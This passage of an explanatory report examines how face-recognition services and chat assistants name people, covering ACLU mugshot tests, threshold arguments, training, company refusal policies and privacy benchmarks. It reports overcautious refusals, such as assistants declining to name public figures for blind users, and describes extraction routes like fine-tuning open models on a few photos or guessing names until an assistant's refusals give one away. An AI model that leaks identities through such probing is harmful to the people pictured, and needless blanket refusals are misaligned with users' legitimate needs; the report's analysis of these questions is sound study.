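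KBS's own model scored 97.2% on the same 1,736 people, but the comparison favours it. The engineers shuffled their collection, trained the model on nine tenths of it and tested it on the rest, so many test pictures probably came from the same programmes as the training pictures. The model had also been trained on pictures of everyone in the test, so it never had to recognise that a face was not on its list. The cloud service was searching a worldwide list and had the option of returning no name.

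Even with those allowances, getting fewer than half the pictures right is a weak result for people the service had shown it could name. The provider may have had few reference photographs of Korean stars, or its network may have been less accurate on Korean faces. KBS had also deliberately collected pictures with varied poses, lighting, make-up and ages. The test can't separate these causes, but whatever the cause, the service worked poorly for a Korean customer, and KBS built its own system.

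### Skin type and gender

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial face services for differences by skin type and gender. The tests, run in October 2019, used CelebSET, a benchmark of celebrity photographs assembled for the study. One task was naming the person in the photograph, which the researchers tested at Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, another seller of image-recognition software. They found gaps by both skin type and gender.

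A gap in naming accuracy is harder to interpret than a gap in face detection, because it can come from the service's list of celebrities as well as from its network. In an invented example, a service correctly names listed people in 95% of pictures, whatever their skin type. Its list includes 98% of the lighter-skinned actors in a benchmark and 88% of the darker-skinned ones. It will name the lighter-skinned actors in 93% of pictures and the darker-skinned ones in 84%, even though it compares faces equally well for both groups. The provider could close that gap by adding the missing actors to its list. If the network were worse at telling darker faces apart, a longer list would not help and could add false matches.

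There is a hint of a gender gap in Hong and colleagues' data, although the researchers did not present it as a finding. Among the 45 political figures, recall was below 80% for 4 of the 10 women (Carly Fiorina, Kellyanne Conway, Michelle Obama and Tulsi Gabbard) and for 3 of the 35 men. All 45 were evidently on Amazon's list, so missing entries can't explain the difference. However, ten women are too few to show whether the gap is real, and the kind of footage varied from person to person. People filmed mostly in studio interviews are easier to recognise than people filmed at rallies.

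Lower recall for one group can distort customers' use of the results. A broadcaster that used celebrity recognition to measure women's airtime would undercount it if the software missed women more often. Hong and colleagues found a similar undercount with their own gender classifier, which was separate from Amazon's. It labelled 28.9% of the faces in the news as female. Because it mistook women for men more often than men for women, they estimated that correcting for its errors would raise the share to 30.4%.

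Raji and colleagues warn that a well-meant audit can harm the people it is supposed to protect, especially when it deals with facial recognition. One reason is that testing whether software names darker-skinned women correctly requires labelled photographs of them, so an audit such as CelebSET creates another collection of named faces. Error rates also don't show whether a service should name someone at all. A service that is equally accurate for every group could still list people who object, or help a customer follow them.

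### The ACLU tests used mugshots

The best-known tests of Rekognition used face search rather than the celebrity feature. The ACLU tested it on members of Congress in 2018, and its Massachusetts branch tested it on athletes in 2019. The people searched for were famous, but the testers had filled the collections with arrest photographs, so the software could only return mugshots.

*Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes the first test, which cost $12.33. The ACLU used Amazon's default settings to search 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs for matches to a public photograph of every senator and representative. The software falsely matched 28 members, about 5% of Congress.

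According to Snow, nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. That is 11 of the 28, so about 10% of members of colour were falsely matched, compared with 4% of white members. If race had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance between 1% and 2% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, but the network may not be the only cause. If people of colour were overrepresented in the arrest photographs, members of colour had more potential lookalikes to match. Snow does not give the makeup of the collection.

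In the second test, the ACLU's Massachusetts branch searched 20,000 mugshots for matches to the official headshots of 188 athletes from four New England teams. Amazon's software falsely matched 27 of the athletes, about one in seven, including Duron Harmon of the New England Patriots. An independent computer scientist verified the results, according to ACLU of Massachusetts' *Facial recognition technology falsely identifies famous athletes*. Harmon's fame was irrelevant to a search of mugshots, and the celebrity feature might have named him correctly from the same headshot. Boston.com's report on the test, *Amazon’s facial recognition technology mistakenly matched Duron Harmon with a mugshot* (2019), confused the two functions when it opened by suggesting that three Super Bowl wins had not made him famous enough for Amazon's software.

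Both tests measured only false alarms, not how often the software finds people who are in the gallery. The 5% and 14% figures don't carry over to celebrity recognition, which uses a different gallery and threshold.

### The argument over the threshold

Amazon replied that the ACLU had chosen the wrong threshold. Boston.com reported that both tests used Rekognition's default similarity threshold of 80%, as did a third test in which the software falsely matched more than one in five California state legislators. According to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), Amazon said in its first statement in July 2018 that 80% was acceptable for photographs of hot dogs, chairs and animals but not for identifying individuals, and that it guided police customers to use at least 95%. A day later, Wood recommended 99% for police work and wrote that Amazon had repeated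 the Congress test at that setting and found no false matches. GeekWire reported that Amazon's comparison set contained 850,000 faces, 34 times as many as the ACLU had used.

The ACLU answered that it had tested the product as Amazon supplied it, and that Amazon's own website gave 80% as the setting for checking a user's identity by face. According to an ACLU timeline (2018), Amazon and a sheriff's office in Oregon published instructions in June 2017 for searching arrest photographs with the threshold at 85%. Kade Crockford of the ACLU's Massachusetts branch told Boston.com that Amazon could write a 99% minimum into the code, and that no law required the police to choose the stricter setting.

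Amazon was right that the threshold matters a great deal, and a test at 80% reveals little about the best the software can do. But Amazon reported only that its own test produced no false matches, which would also be true of a system that never returned any match. To judge the 99% setting, a police force would need to know how many wanted people the software misses at that level. The ACLU had the stronger argument about defaults, because busy customers often leave settings unchanged.

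For celebrity recognition, Amazon had already done something close to what Crockford asked, because customers can't go below its minimum score. Amazon evidently set that minimum low, given the Finder reporter's result. According to GeekWire, Amazon considered the 80% default suitable for uses such as finding celebrities on social media. A low minimum suits an archive, where mistakes are easy to correct, but it is harder to defend when the service misidentifies a stranger in somebody's photograph.

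High confidence scores can also mislead. In examples from *Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?* (2021), Amazon's software correctly identified Nicole Kidman in a real image with 88% confidence. It gave higher scores, 95 to 99%, to three face-swapped versions of that image, and identified two of them as an unrelated actress.

### From 99% right to 16% right

Precision depends on the mix of faces as well as on the software, which is why a film studio and a broadcaster filming football crowds can get such different results from the same service. Let *p* be the share of submitted faces that belong to listed people, *r* the recall, and *f* the share of all other faces to which the service gives a name. Leaving aside listed people who receive each other's names, precision is then

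pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

A customer submits 10,000 faces to a hypothetical service that identifies 95% of celebrities and puts a wrong name on 0.5% of everyone else, or one person in 200.

| Share of faces that belong to celebrities | Celebrities | Right names | Wrong names | Share of names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 25 | About 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | About 50 | About 66% |
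| 0.1% | 10 | 9 or 10 | About 50 | About 16% |

The number of wrong names only doubles from the first row to the last, but the number of correct names falls almost to zero, so precision drops sharply. At these error rates, more than half of the returned names are wrong once fewer than about one face in 190 belongs to a celebrity.

A rule like Google's, which admits only professional footage, keeps customers near the top of the table. In a feature film, many of the faces large enough to identify belong to credited actors. Professional lighting and focus should also raise recall. An archivist can also discard any name that isn't in the film's cast list, much as Hong and colleagues discarded names with little screen time.

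Professional filming does not guarantee accurate results. Cable news is professionally filmed, but most of the rarer names that Amazon's software returned for it were wrong. News cameras record voters, witnesses and passers-by as well as presidents. Accuracy depends on the share of faces that belong to people on the software's list, which a broadcaster can estimate for each kind of programme before deciding how much to check the results.

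The mix of faces also determines how much an unequal error rate matters. In another invented example, the service puts a wrong name on 0.4% of the strangers in one group and 1% in a second, while recall is 95% for both. If half the faces belong to celebrities, precision is 99.6% for the first group and 99.0% for the second, a gap that few customers would notice. If celebrities make up 1% of the faces, precision falls to 71% and 49%. A test on studio portraits could therefore miss a disparity that would be obvious in pictures of a crowd.

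Private snapshots belong at the bottom of the table or below it. If one face in 10,000 in people's holiday and family pictures is on the list, the service in the table would get fewer than 2% of its names right. The provider could compensate by raising the match threshold a long way. To reach 99% precision when celebrities make up 0.1% of the faces, the service would have to cut the share of strangers it misnames from one in 200 to about one in 100,000 without losing any recall.

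People don't submit snapshots at random. Someone who photographs a man in a restaurant and looks him up may well have a reason to think he is famous, so such pictures probably include a higher share of real celebrities than snapshots in general. But the usual reason is that he looks like an actor. The software is most likely to misname strangers who look like actors, so the share of them it misnames would also be higher than 0.5%.

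## How do chat assistants come to name people, and what do their makers allow?

Chat assistants learned to name famous people as a by-product of learning to describe pictures, without being given a gallery of known faces. GPT-4V, made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures. OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), describes two stages of training. The model first learned to predict the next word in a large collection of text and images from the internet and licensed sources. OpenAI then trained it further on people's judgements of its answers. The first stage largely determines which faces a model can recognise, and the second largely determines whether it will name them.

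### From captions to names

An assistant's software cuts a picture into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers that the language model can process alongside words. In Claude, Anthropic's assistant, the squares measure 28 by 28 pixels, according to the company's developer guide, *Vision*.

During training, the model tries to predict the words that go with a picture, and each poor prediction leads to a small adjustment. Captions for pictures of famous people usually contain their names. If a caption begins with an actor's name, a model that has linked her face to that name will predict the caption better than one that hasn't. A single picture teaches the model little, because the name could just as well belong to the dress or the red carpet. Over hundreds of pictures, the dresses and carpets change while the face stays much the same, so the model learns to link the name to the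 face.

The model stores this link in the same numbers that hold its knowledge of grammar and geography. It has no separate entry for the actor that an engineer could look up, correct or delete.

The model's ability to recognise someone therefore depends on how often that person appears in captioned pictures. The Decoder reported that GPT-4 could recognise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because its training data included many images of him, but could not recognise people with few pictures on the internet. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said the people it could identify were primarily public figures, such as those with a Wikipedia page. According to the Deccan Herald, she said that it recognised Altman but not others at the company.

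A chat model may well have learned the faces of some of the journalists in Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, which also favoured people who appeared often on the web. But nobody can search a model the way Adam Harvey could search that dataset's list of names. The only test is to show the model a photograph, and if it refuses to answer, the tester still doesn't know whether it recognised the face.

A chat model also stops learning new faces when its training ends. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, has reliable knowledge only up to the end of January 2025. The model is unlikely to have learned the face of someone who became famous that summer, whereas a provider with a gallery could add them.

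Deliberately teaching a model one face takes far less material. In *DP²-VL*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that open models, which anyone can download and modify, learned to recognise individuals after further training on a small set of captioned photographs. The company that releases such a model can't control which faces other people add to it. As a defence, the researchers propose making tiny changes to photographs before their owner posts them, so that a model has trouble linking the face to a name.

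### A name without a score

An assistant produces a name the way it produces any other word, by choosing among possible continuations according to their probability, and it has no match threshold.

Suppose a user uploads a studio portrait of an actor and asks who it is. The model assigns a probability of 90% to the actor's name and 4% to an answer such as "I don't know" (all figures here are invented). When the user then uploads a picture of a stranger who resembles the actor, the model assigns 45% to the actor's name, 35% to "I don't know", and the rest to various other names. An assistant that always picks the most likely answer names the actor both times.

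Further training can make a model more likely to answer "I don't know", which has much the same effect as raising a threshold. But engineers can't set the level as a single number, and the user normally sees only a sentence, without the match confidence that Amazon's software returns. An early tester of GPT-4V complained that it had "very confidently" reported a menu item that wasn't there, and a chat model could give a wrong name in the same tone.

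### Three routes to a name, on one photograph

An assistant can also name someone without recognising their face. For example, a press photograph might show a goalkeeper lifting a cup. Her shirt has the number 1 and a club badge on it, and a banner behind her gives the competition and the year. A steward beside her wears a name badge that reads "Sam".

| Route | How it leads to a name | The goalkeeper | The steward | A likely mistake |
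|---|---|---|---|---|
| The face | The model links the face to a name it learned in training | Named if she appears in many captioned pictures | No name, or a false one | Naming a lookalike |
| Context | The model reads text and other clues in the picture, or relies on what the user has written | Named from the club, the year and the shirt number, even if the cup hides her face | "Sam", without a surname | Naming the usual goalkeeper when a substitute played |
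| An outside tool | The assistant searches the web and finds a page that names the person | Named from a match report with the same photograph | Named only if some page names him | Taking a name from the wrong caption |

Naming someone from their face depends on the person being famous, but an assistant can use other details in the image to name a private person as easily as a star. If Sam's badge had shown his full name, the assistant could have named him without any prior knowledge of him.

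Anthropic states that Claude doesn't receive image metadata, where photographers often store a caption, a date and a place. Claude could therefore use such a caption to name someone only if it was printed in the picture or typed into the conversation.

The tool route has become more practical as assistants have learned to use software while working on an answer. OpenAI says its o3 and o4-mini models can crop images and search the web during their reasoning. In the example, such a model could enlarge the shirt, read the badge and look up the club's squad for that year. The name would then come from a web page, so the goalkeeper need not have been famous when the model's training ended.

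An ordinary web search finds pages and sometimes copies of the same picture, while Clearview AI and PimEyes search the internet for other pictures of the same face. Agarwal said OpenAI's model did not work as comprehensively as those tools. An assistant connected to one of them would have a gallery, supplied by another company, with many people who aren't famous.

### Why the routes are hard to separate

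An assistant receives the whole picture, not just a cropped face. At Anthropic's patch size, a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 1,296 squares. A face 280 pixels across takes up about 100 of them, and the other 1,200 or so show clothes, background, text and other people.

The model can combine all these clues in one answer. Suppose the club has two goalkeepers who look alike. The face alone favours the reserve by 3 to 1, but the shirt number favours the first-choice goalkeeper by 12 to 1. If the clues are independent, the combined odds are 12 to 3, or 4 to 1, for the first-choice goalkeeper. Training rewards predictions that weigh clues in roughly this way, though a language model doesn't do the calculation explicitly.

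The assistant may then name the right person even when the face looks more like someone else's, or name the wrong person for reasons unrelated to the face. For example, a poster for a remake could lead an assistant to name the original cast, because the title and costumes match thousands of older captions.

This makes it difficult to enforce a rule that allows context but not faces. A user who reads "this is probably the club's first-choice goalkeeper, given the number on her shirt" can't tell whether the assistant used the number to identify her or only to justify a name it got from her face. The explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the name. One way to check is to cover the face and ask again. If the assistant still names her, the context was enough; otherwise, the face probably contributed.

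### OpenAI's refusal in 2023

OpenAI faced the question early because blind people wanted to know who and what was in their pictures. In March 2023, OpenAI and Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people who are blind or have low vision, began working on an app that describes photographs taken with a phone. Nearly 200 people took part in the pilot. By September there were 16,000 testers, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day.

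Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including their own, those of people they met and those in social media posts. One was grateful for descriptions of relatives who had died. OpenAI acknowledged that sighted people get this kind of information by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror.

That summer the app stopped describing people. The Decoder reported that it still described surroundings, but that faces now appeared blurred. According to the Deccan Herald, one user was disappointed because he felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. The newspaper also said the change reflected OpenAI's concern about releasing a capability it didn't want to release. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* adds that OpenAI thought face features might cause it legal trouble in places that require consent to use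 biometric data.

When OpenAI released GPT-4V more widely in September 2023, it had trained the model to refuse to identify anyone, famous or not. It was designing a compromise for Be My Eyes that would let the app describe a person's face but not name the person. The compromise resembles the exception Microsoft had made a year earlier for Seeing AI, its own app for blind users. OpenAI also hoped to eventually let blind people identify others as sighted people do, while addressing its concerns about privacy and bias.

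The refusals went beyond names. After testing how accurately the model judged gender, age and race, OpenAI made it refuse most requests about such traits. It also made the model refuse questions a picture can't answer, such as what job a woman has. Microsoft had withdrawn its gender and age features in 2022 for partly similar reasons. OpenAI called its handling of unsupported guesses about people "a conservative approach" and hoped to allow more answers in low-risk contexts later.

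Nearly two years after that launch, at least one of its main models still refused to name famous faces. In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 declined to name Barack Obama in a photograph from his 2008 presidential campaign.

### Anthropic's rule for every face

Anthropic states its current rule in its guide for developers: Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". The guide applies to all its models and makes no exception for public figures. The rule has hardly changed in two years. In an older version of the guide, whose sample code uses a model from June 2024, Anthropic already wrote that Claude could not be used to identify people in images, and explained that "identify" meant "name".

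Anthropic's way of applying the rule seems to have changed more. In August 2024, the software developer Willison (2024) quoted the system prompt for Claude's apps, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Under this prompt, Claude had to respond "as if it is completely face blind" and never name a person from their face or imply that it recognised anyone.

The same instructions let Claude discuss a person in a picture if the user said who it was, as long as Claude never confirmed the identification. If a user uploaded a photograph, said it showed a certain senator and asked about the senator's career, Claude could answer. But if the user named the wrong senator, Claude couldn't correct the mistake, because that would reveal that it recognised the face.

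The instructions governed the model's behaviour but did not show what it could recognise. Willison wondered whether the versions of Claude that developers use directly, without the app's instructions, might be better at recognising faces than he had thought. But Anthropic's guide for those developers already contained the ban, so the policy applied both inside and outside the app.

By autumn 2025 Anthropic had published system prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that contained no rule about faces. According to the guide, Claude would still refuse to identify people from their faces, so someone who read only the prompts would miss this rule. The models most likely refuse now because of their training, although Anthropic could also be using other controls.

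The current guide doesn't explain what Claude should do with a name badge or a caption. Read literally, the ban covers any way of naming a person in an image. But the guide also advises developers to make important text in images legible, so Anthropic clearly expects Claude to read text, which often includes names. Reporting that a badge says "Sam" is probably acceptable, but stating that the man in the picture is Sam comes closer to what the ban forbids.

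Since the ban covers everyone, Anthropic doesn't have to decide who counts as a public figure. The guide refers readers to Anthropic's Usage Policy, which deals with what users do. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a page on the company's terms, the policy prohibits collecting or accessing private information without permission, and it counts biometric data, including facial recognition, as private information. The quoted clause doesn't distinguish between famous and unknown faces either.

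### Amazon refuses in one product and names in another

Amazon's RecognizeCelebrities returns the names of famous people to anyone with an AWS account. Amazon's Nova chat models, however, refuse to identify or name individuals in images, documents or videos, according to AWS's *Image understanding limitations*.

One plausible technical reason for this difference is that Amazon controls its celebrity list but has no comparable way to inspect the faces a Nova model has learned. Another is that a general model also receives family snapshots, where false matches are a bigger problem than in feature films. AWS doesn't give either reason in its list of limitations, so both are guesses.

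AWS writes that its Nova models will refuse to identify people, but also that they "do not support the capability", which suggests that they can't. It lists this restriction alongside real weaknesses, such as trouble with small text. Anthropic's guide likewise lists its ban among Claude's "limitations", next to poor counting. A developer could easily conclude that these models are unable to recognise faces, but a policy of refusal doesn't establish that.

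### Google, Meta and Microsoft

In mid-2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Scout both named Obama in the same campaign photograph that GPT-4.1 declined to discuss. For a portrait of a man who was not widely known, Gemini answered that the picture contained no notable people. This is similar to the "No Match" result from Hive's celebrity service, although Gemini has no list to check. Two photographs are too few to establish how reliably either model separates famous people from others, and a model's answers don't show what its maker permits.

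Even so, the Gemini result contrasts with Google's vetting of media companies. In the last months of Google's celebrity-recognition service, Gemini, a general-purpose model, named a former president on request, with no review of who was asking. Google had allowed a similar contrast with Google Lens in 2019.

Google would have deliberately left Obama out of its gallery of actors and athletes, but Gemini learned his face because he is one of the most photographed people in the world.

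Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's GPT models through Azure, alongside its own face products. Its 2022 restrictions applied to three older products, so they don't by themselves govern how a chat model on Azure handles faces. Microsoft later recommended Face for face tasks and GPT models for much other image analysis. That advice is consistent with keeping identification behind Limited Access, but it doesn't prohibit a chat model from naming someone.

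The blurring of faces in 2023 isn't evidence that Microsoft extended its own restrictions to chat models, because the Deccan Herald attributes the change to OpenAI's concerns. Blurring would be an effective safeguard against identifying people by their faces, since a model can't recognise features it never receives, and it would leave shirt numbers and captions readable.

### What the tests measured

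OpenAI's internal test is the most direct measurement of refusal. For public figures, it used photographs from two research collections of celebrities and one of members of Congress. For what OpenAI called semi-private and private individuals, it used pictures of employees. GPT-4V refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

OpenAI measured accuracy by giving the model five possible answers to choose from, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The 0% score therefore reflects training to refuse and does not measure how well the model could recognise a face.

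Even the model's refusals to name OpenAI employees are hard to interpret. Agarwal said that the model could not recognise any of the company's staff except Altman, so it may have had no correct answer to withhold when it refused to name an unknown engineer. It probably could have correctly named a senator it refused to identify. OpenAI reported one refusal rate for the whole class of requests, which doesn't separate the two cases.

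A 98% refusal rate can also leave a fair number of exceptions. Be My Eyes testers sent 25,000 requests a day. If one in ten had asked for a name (a share invented for illustration), a 2% failure rate would have meant 50 answers a day that should have been refusals. Based on OpenAI's accuracy figure, few if any of those would have given the right name, but a wrong name can also do harm.

Two academic groups have tested models from several makers. *Red Teaming Visual Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced 5,200 difficult questions about pictures. Of these, 400 concern privacy and ask for personal information, such as which professional achievement the person in the picture is most proud of. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more than 50 models could connect scattered facts and pictures that belonged to the same person.

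| | Li and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Famous people | Photographs of real celebrities | None |
| Private people | Computer-generated faces | 40 invented people, with 10 images and a written profile each |
| Task | Answer with caution about celebrities, refuse about private people | Link images, documents and personal details |
| Models | GPT-4V and open models of the time | Five commercial models and 48 open ones |
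| Main result | GPT-4V 7.04 out of 10, open models 3.63 to 5.55 | 60% of widely used models could link information about individuals, with up to 80% accuracy |

Li and colleagues distinguished between celebrities and private people, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon avoided doing. They labelled questions about celebrities "caution" and questions about private people "refuse". Under those labels, a model's answer depends on whether the face is famous, so in practice the model must try to recognise the person even when it ends up refusing.

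The scores are grades that GPT-4V gave each answer on a scale up to 10, not refusal rates. GPT-4V graded its own answers as well as those of its competitors. Human graders mostly agreed with it about which answers deserved more than 5, so the self-grading may not have distorted the ranking much. But the privacy score combines questions about celebrities and private people. A model that refused every question would have treated the private people correctly but the celebrities too strictly. This may be one reason why GPT-4V, which OpenAI had trained to refuse broadly, did worse on privacy than on eight of the other nine tasks.

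Training on human preferences didn't automatically help either. LLaVA-RLHF-7B, an open model with such training, scored 3.63 on privacy, while a closely related model without it scored 4.75. The effect presumably depends on whether the people who supply the judgements consider privacy.

Using computer-generated faces protects real people, but it means the test can't measure how often a model would correctly identify somebody with no public role. A generated face has no true name, so any name the model gives is invented.

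Sun and colleagues' benchmark has the same limit because its 40 people are invented, so no model could have learned their faces in training. It therefore tests whether a model can use context and comparison to work out that a face in one picture, a name on a document and an address in a third source belong to the same person. An open model from Alibaba, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, scored 0.874 out of 1 across these reasoning tasks. The researchers counted refusals as failures to extract information, so a high score means that a model was able and willing to extract it.

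They also measured how well models spot and read private details such as faces, names and identity numbers. The commercial models' scores ranged from 0.342 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 0.579 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.401 and the newer GPT-5 at 0.505. The task didn't involve naming celebrities, so these scores can't rank the companies on that. But they suggest that refusing to name faces only partly protects private people. If a photograph contains a badge, a letter or a house number, a capable model may be able to connect the person to a name without recognising the face.

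None of the three tests measures how often an assistant names a public figure correctly, gives a private person a false name, and gives a private person their real name. A single refusal rate can't replace those numbers. An assistant that refuses everyone would score perfectly on private people but name no celebrities, and one that names every celebrity correctly might also give celebrities' names to strangers. A useful test would need photographs of public figures and of private people who had agreed to take part. It would also have to show each photograph twice, once whole and once with only the face visible, to separate names that come from the face from names that come from other clues, such as a shirt.

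## What are the arguments for and against letting an assistant name public figures?

OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse to name anyone, but in its safety report it asked whether models should identify public figures such as the mathematician Alan Turing, and whether blind people should get special consideration. Companies still differ on public figures. Anthropic and Amazon have their chat models refuse to name them, while Google's Gemini named Barack Obama when a tester asked in 2025.

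People in this debate mostly disagree about whether an assistant should refuse to name anyone or make an exception for public figures. Few of them want it to name every stranger.

### What blind users lose

Matt King, a blind engineer at Facebook, argued for an exception. He told The Independent that if everyone else could see that a picture showed Donald Trump, "I should be able to know that too".

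Many blind people had asked for names before chat assistants existed. When Facebook developed automatic alt text, a short machine-written description of a photo that screen-reading software reads aloud, face recognition was among the features participants requested most, according to *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021). A prototype in *The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions on Photo-Sharing Experiences* (2018) gave each person's name and whether they were smiling with their eyes open. Facebook's descriptions later named users who had opted in. Facebook stopped this in November 2021, when it deleted its stored face data, according to an update to its *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021).

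Sixteen blind and low-vision people kept a diary for two weeks while using an app that describes photos, in a study by Gonzalez and Collins (2024), *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*. One of their most common goals was to identify a subject in the scene, though that category may include objects as well as people.

An exception for public figures would meet only part of blind users' demand for names. On social media, people mostly want the names of friends and relatives, whom the exception wouldn't cover. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* points out that in most other settings, a name helps a blind user only if the person is a public figure. It cites a photograph of the Kennedy assassination described as "ten people, car", which is accurate but leaves out why people would look at the picture.

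Opponents reply that a good description gives blind people most of what they need without a name. Be My Eyes took a similar position in 2023, when its app began hiding faces. David Redmond, writing for the charity Vision Ireland, described heated arguments among users in Facebook groups. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), the company shared users' frustration but wrote that "we aren't talking about facial identification". It wanted blind people to be able to check their own appearance and enjoy family photos. Users' anger is therefore good evidence that blind people want faces described, but much weaker evidence that they want names.

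For news photographs, though, a description is a poor substitute for a name. "A man in a dark suit at a lectern" could describe many politicians, while a sighted reader would recognize him at once.

A wrong name may also do more harm to a blind user, who can't check it against the picture. In the diary study, participants rated the app's descriptions 2.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 2.43 out of 4 for trust on average. In *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of blind people who used the Be My Eyes app, eight participants reported problems with how the app described traits such as gender and age. Both results suggest that users would need some way to check names, though neither measures how accurately current models name famous people.

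Be My Eyes lets users switch from the AI assistant to a sighted volunteer, who can presumably name a president they recognise. If so, the assistant's refusal to name the president delays the blind user without protecting the president.

A maker could instead let its assistant name public figures only for blind users. The maker would then have to ask people to prove they are blind, or accept that anyone could claim to be. A rule that covers every user avoids this problem.

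### What a name adds to a famous face

Supporters of naming argue that a head of state's identity is already public. The leader's face appears on posters and in newspapers, and an ordinary image search will usually find the name, so a refusal inconveniences the user without keeping anything secret.

For years, museums have let staff name public figures in image descriptions. Cooper Hewitt, a design museum in New York, advises staff to name a recognisable person and also describe how they look. It warns that naming someone may not be appropriate if they aren't a public figure and the context doesn't make their identity important. The Museum of Contemporary Art Chicago tells staff to "feel free" to identify clearly recognisable figures, and its examples include Jesus, Madonna and Bozo the Clown.

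News readers and fact-checkers also have a practical need to identify people in photographs. Suppose a photograph of a politician at a banker's party circulates with a caption that misidentifies him as a finance minister. An assistant that may name public figures could point out the mistake, but Anthropic's 2024 instructions for Claude's apps would have prevented Claude from doing so.

But a careful fact-checker wouldn't rely on the assistant's answer, because software can match a face-swapped image to a celebrity with high confidence, as Amazon's did with altered pictures of Nicole Kidman. The name is a useful lead, which the fact-checker can follow up by finding the original photograph or calling the minister's office. An assistant can also help without using the face, by reading a nameplate or finding an earlier copy of the picture with a different caption.

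The main reply to the argument from publicity is that a photograph can show where someone was and with whom, which may be private even if the person's face is well known. If a passer-by photographs a senator at a fertility clinic without recognising her, an assistant that names her would reveal something about her health.

Public figures also face stalking and harassment, and BSR found in its assessment for Google that celebrities can be a vulnerable group. How much an assistant adds to that danger depends on what the harasser already knows. A man obsessed with a film star doesn't need software to identify her. He might want help searching thousands of street photographs for her, but that danger comes more from bulk access than from answering one question about one picture.

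The danger is different for someone with modest fame. Suppose a man photographs a woman in a bar because he finds her attractive, and she had a supporting role in a television series six years ago. If an assistant recognises her and tells him her name, it creates a new risk for her, because he can now look for her social media accounts and perhaps her home town.

Naming someone is most useful when the user doesn't recognise the face, and such people tend to be less famous. For a serving president, both the benefit and the harm to privacy are usually small. Both are greater for a supporting actor. The harmlessness of naming heads of state is therefore a good argument for allowing an assistant to name them, but it doesn't support an exception for everyone with a Wikipedia article.

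Naming dead public figures is easier to justify. In *Person identification evaluations*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, one user found it perplexing that GPT-4V wouldn't recognise prominent people who had died. Identifying Alan Turing in a photograph can't expose him to stalking, and a student with an unlabelled photograph of him has a good reason to ask who he is. The assistant still has to avoid giving Turing's name to a living man who looks like him.

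### Checking every face to find the famous ones

An assistant can't know that a face belongs to a private person until it has tried to recognise the face. Opponents conclude that an exception for public figures subjects everyone else to face recognition too, including people in the background who don't know someone has uploaded their picture.

NameTag was an unreleased feature that Meta designed to identify people seen through the camera in its Ray-Ban glasses. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system turned captured faces into biometric signatures. It also stored faces it didn't recognise on the user's own device, so it would have kept a record even of strangers it couldn't identify.

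The argument is weaker against a chat model that works without a gallery. Such a model converts the whole photograph into numbers whatever the user asks, so it processes a stranger's face even when the question is about the colour of her coat. A rule against naming people changes the model's answer but usually not the processing before it. To avoid processing strangers' faces at all, the maker would have to hide faces before the model receives the picture. Microsoft did this with its Bing chatbot in 2023, when some users saw the message "privacy blur hides faces from Bing chat", according to the Deccan Herald.

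Naming public figures still has a different purpose from describing a coat, which a model can do without identifying the wearer. To name public figures, a model has to try to identify every face the user asks about. European law gives this difference in purpose some weight.

### What a selective refusal reveals

If an assistant names only public figures, its refusal to name someone suggests that the person is private. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant names public figures in 90% of their photographs and declines to name private people in 99% of theirs. A user thinks there is a 20% chance that the woman in a photograph is a public figure. If the assistant declines to name her, that chance falls to about 2.5%.

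| Out of 1,000 such photographs | Assistant gives a name | Assistant declines |
|---|---|---|
| 200 of public figures | 180 | 20 |
| 800 of private people | 8 | 792 |

The assistant refuses to name the person in 812 photographs, and only 20 of those show a public figure. A refusal therefore lowers the user's estimate of the chance that the person is a public figure from 20% to about 2.5%. If the assistant refused to name anyone, the estimate would stay at 20%.

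This usually reveals very little, because nearly everyone is a private person and most users would have assumed this one was too. It could matter to someone who benefits from people thinking she is well known, or to a woman whose harasser would be more cautious if he thought she had lawyers and a large following. But these cases are fairly unusual, and the assistant still doesn't name the person.

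Vague wording doesn't remove the leak, even if the assistant answers "I can't say who this is" both when it fails to recognise a celebrity and when it decides that the person is private. The table already combines those cases, and the user's estimate still falls to 2.5%. For the estimate to be 10% instead, the assistant would have to decline to name the person in 44% of photographs of public figures, which would defeat much of the purpose of naming them.

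The wording of a refusal matters more when a model recognises a private person, for instance because her picture appeared in many news stories after an accident. If the model responds "I don't recognise this person" to photos of some strangers but "I don't name private individuals" to a photo of her, the second response reveals that it has linked her face to something.

Follow-up questions can turn that hint into a name. If a user has narrowed a stranger down to three names and tries each in turn, an assistant that rejects two and declines to comment on the third has identified her. The same method works with photographs if the assistant will say whether two pictures show the same person. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse that request as well. An assistant that names public figures would have to respond the same way to right and wrong guesses about private people, though it could still correct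 a false claim that a photograph shows the president.

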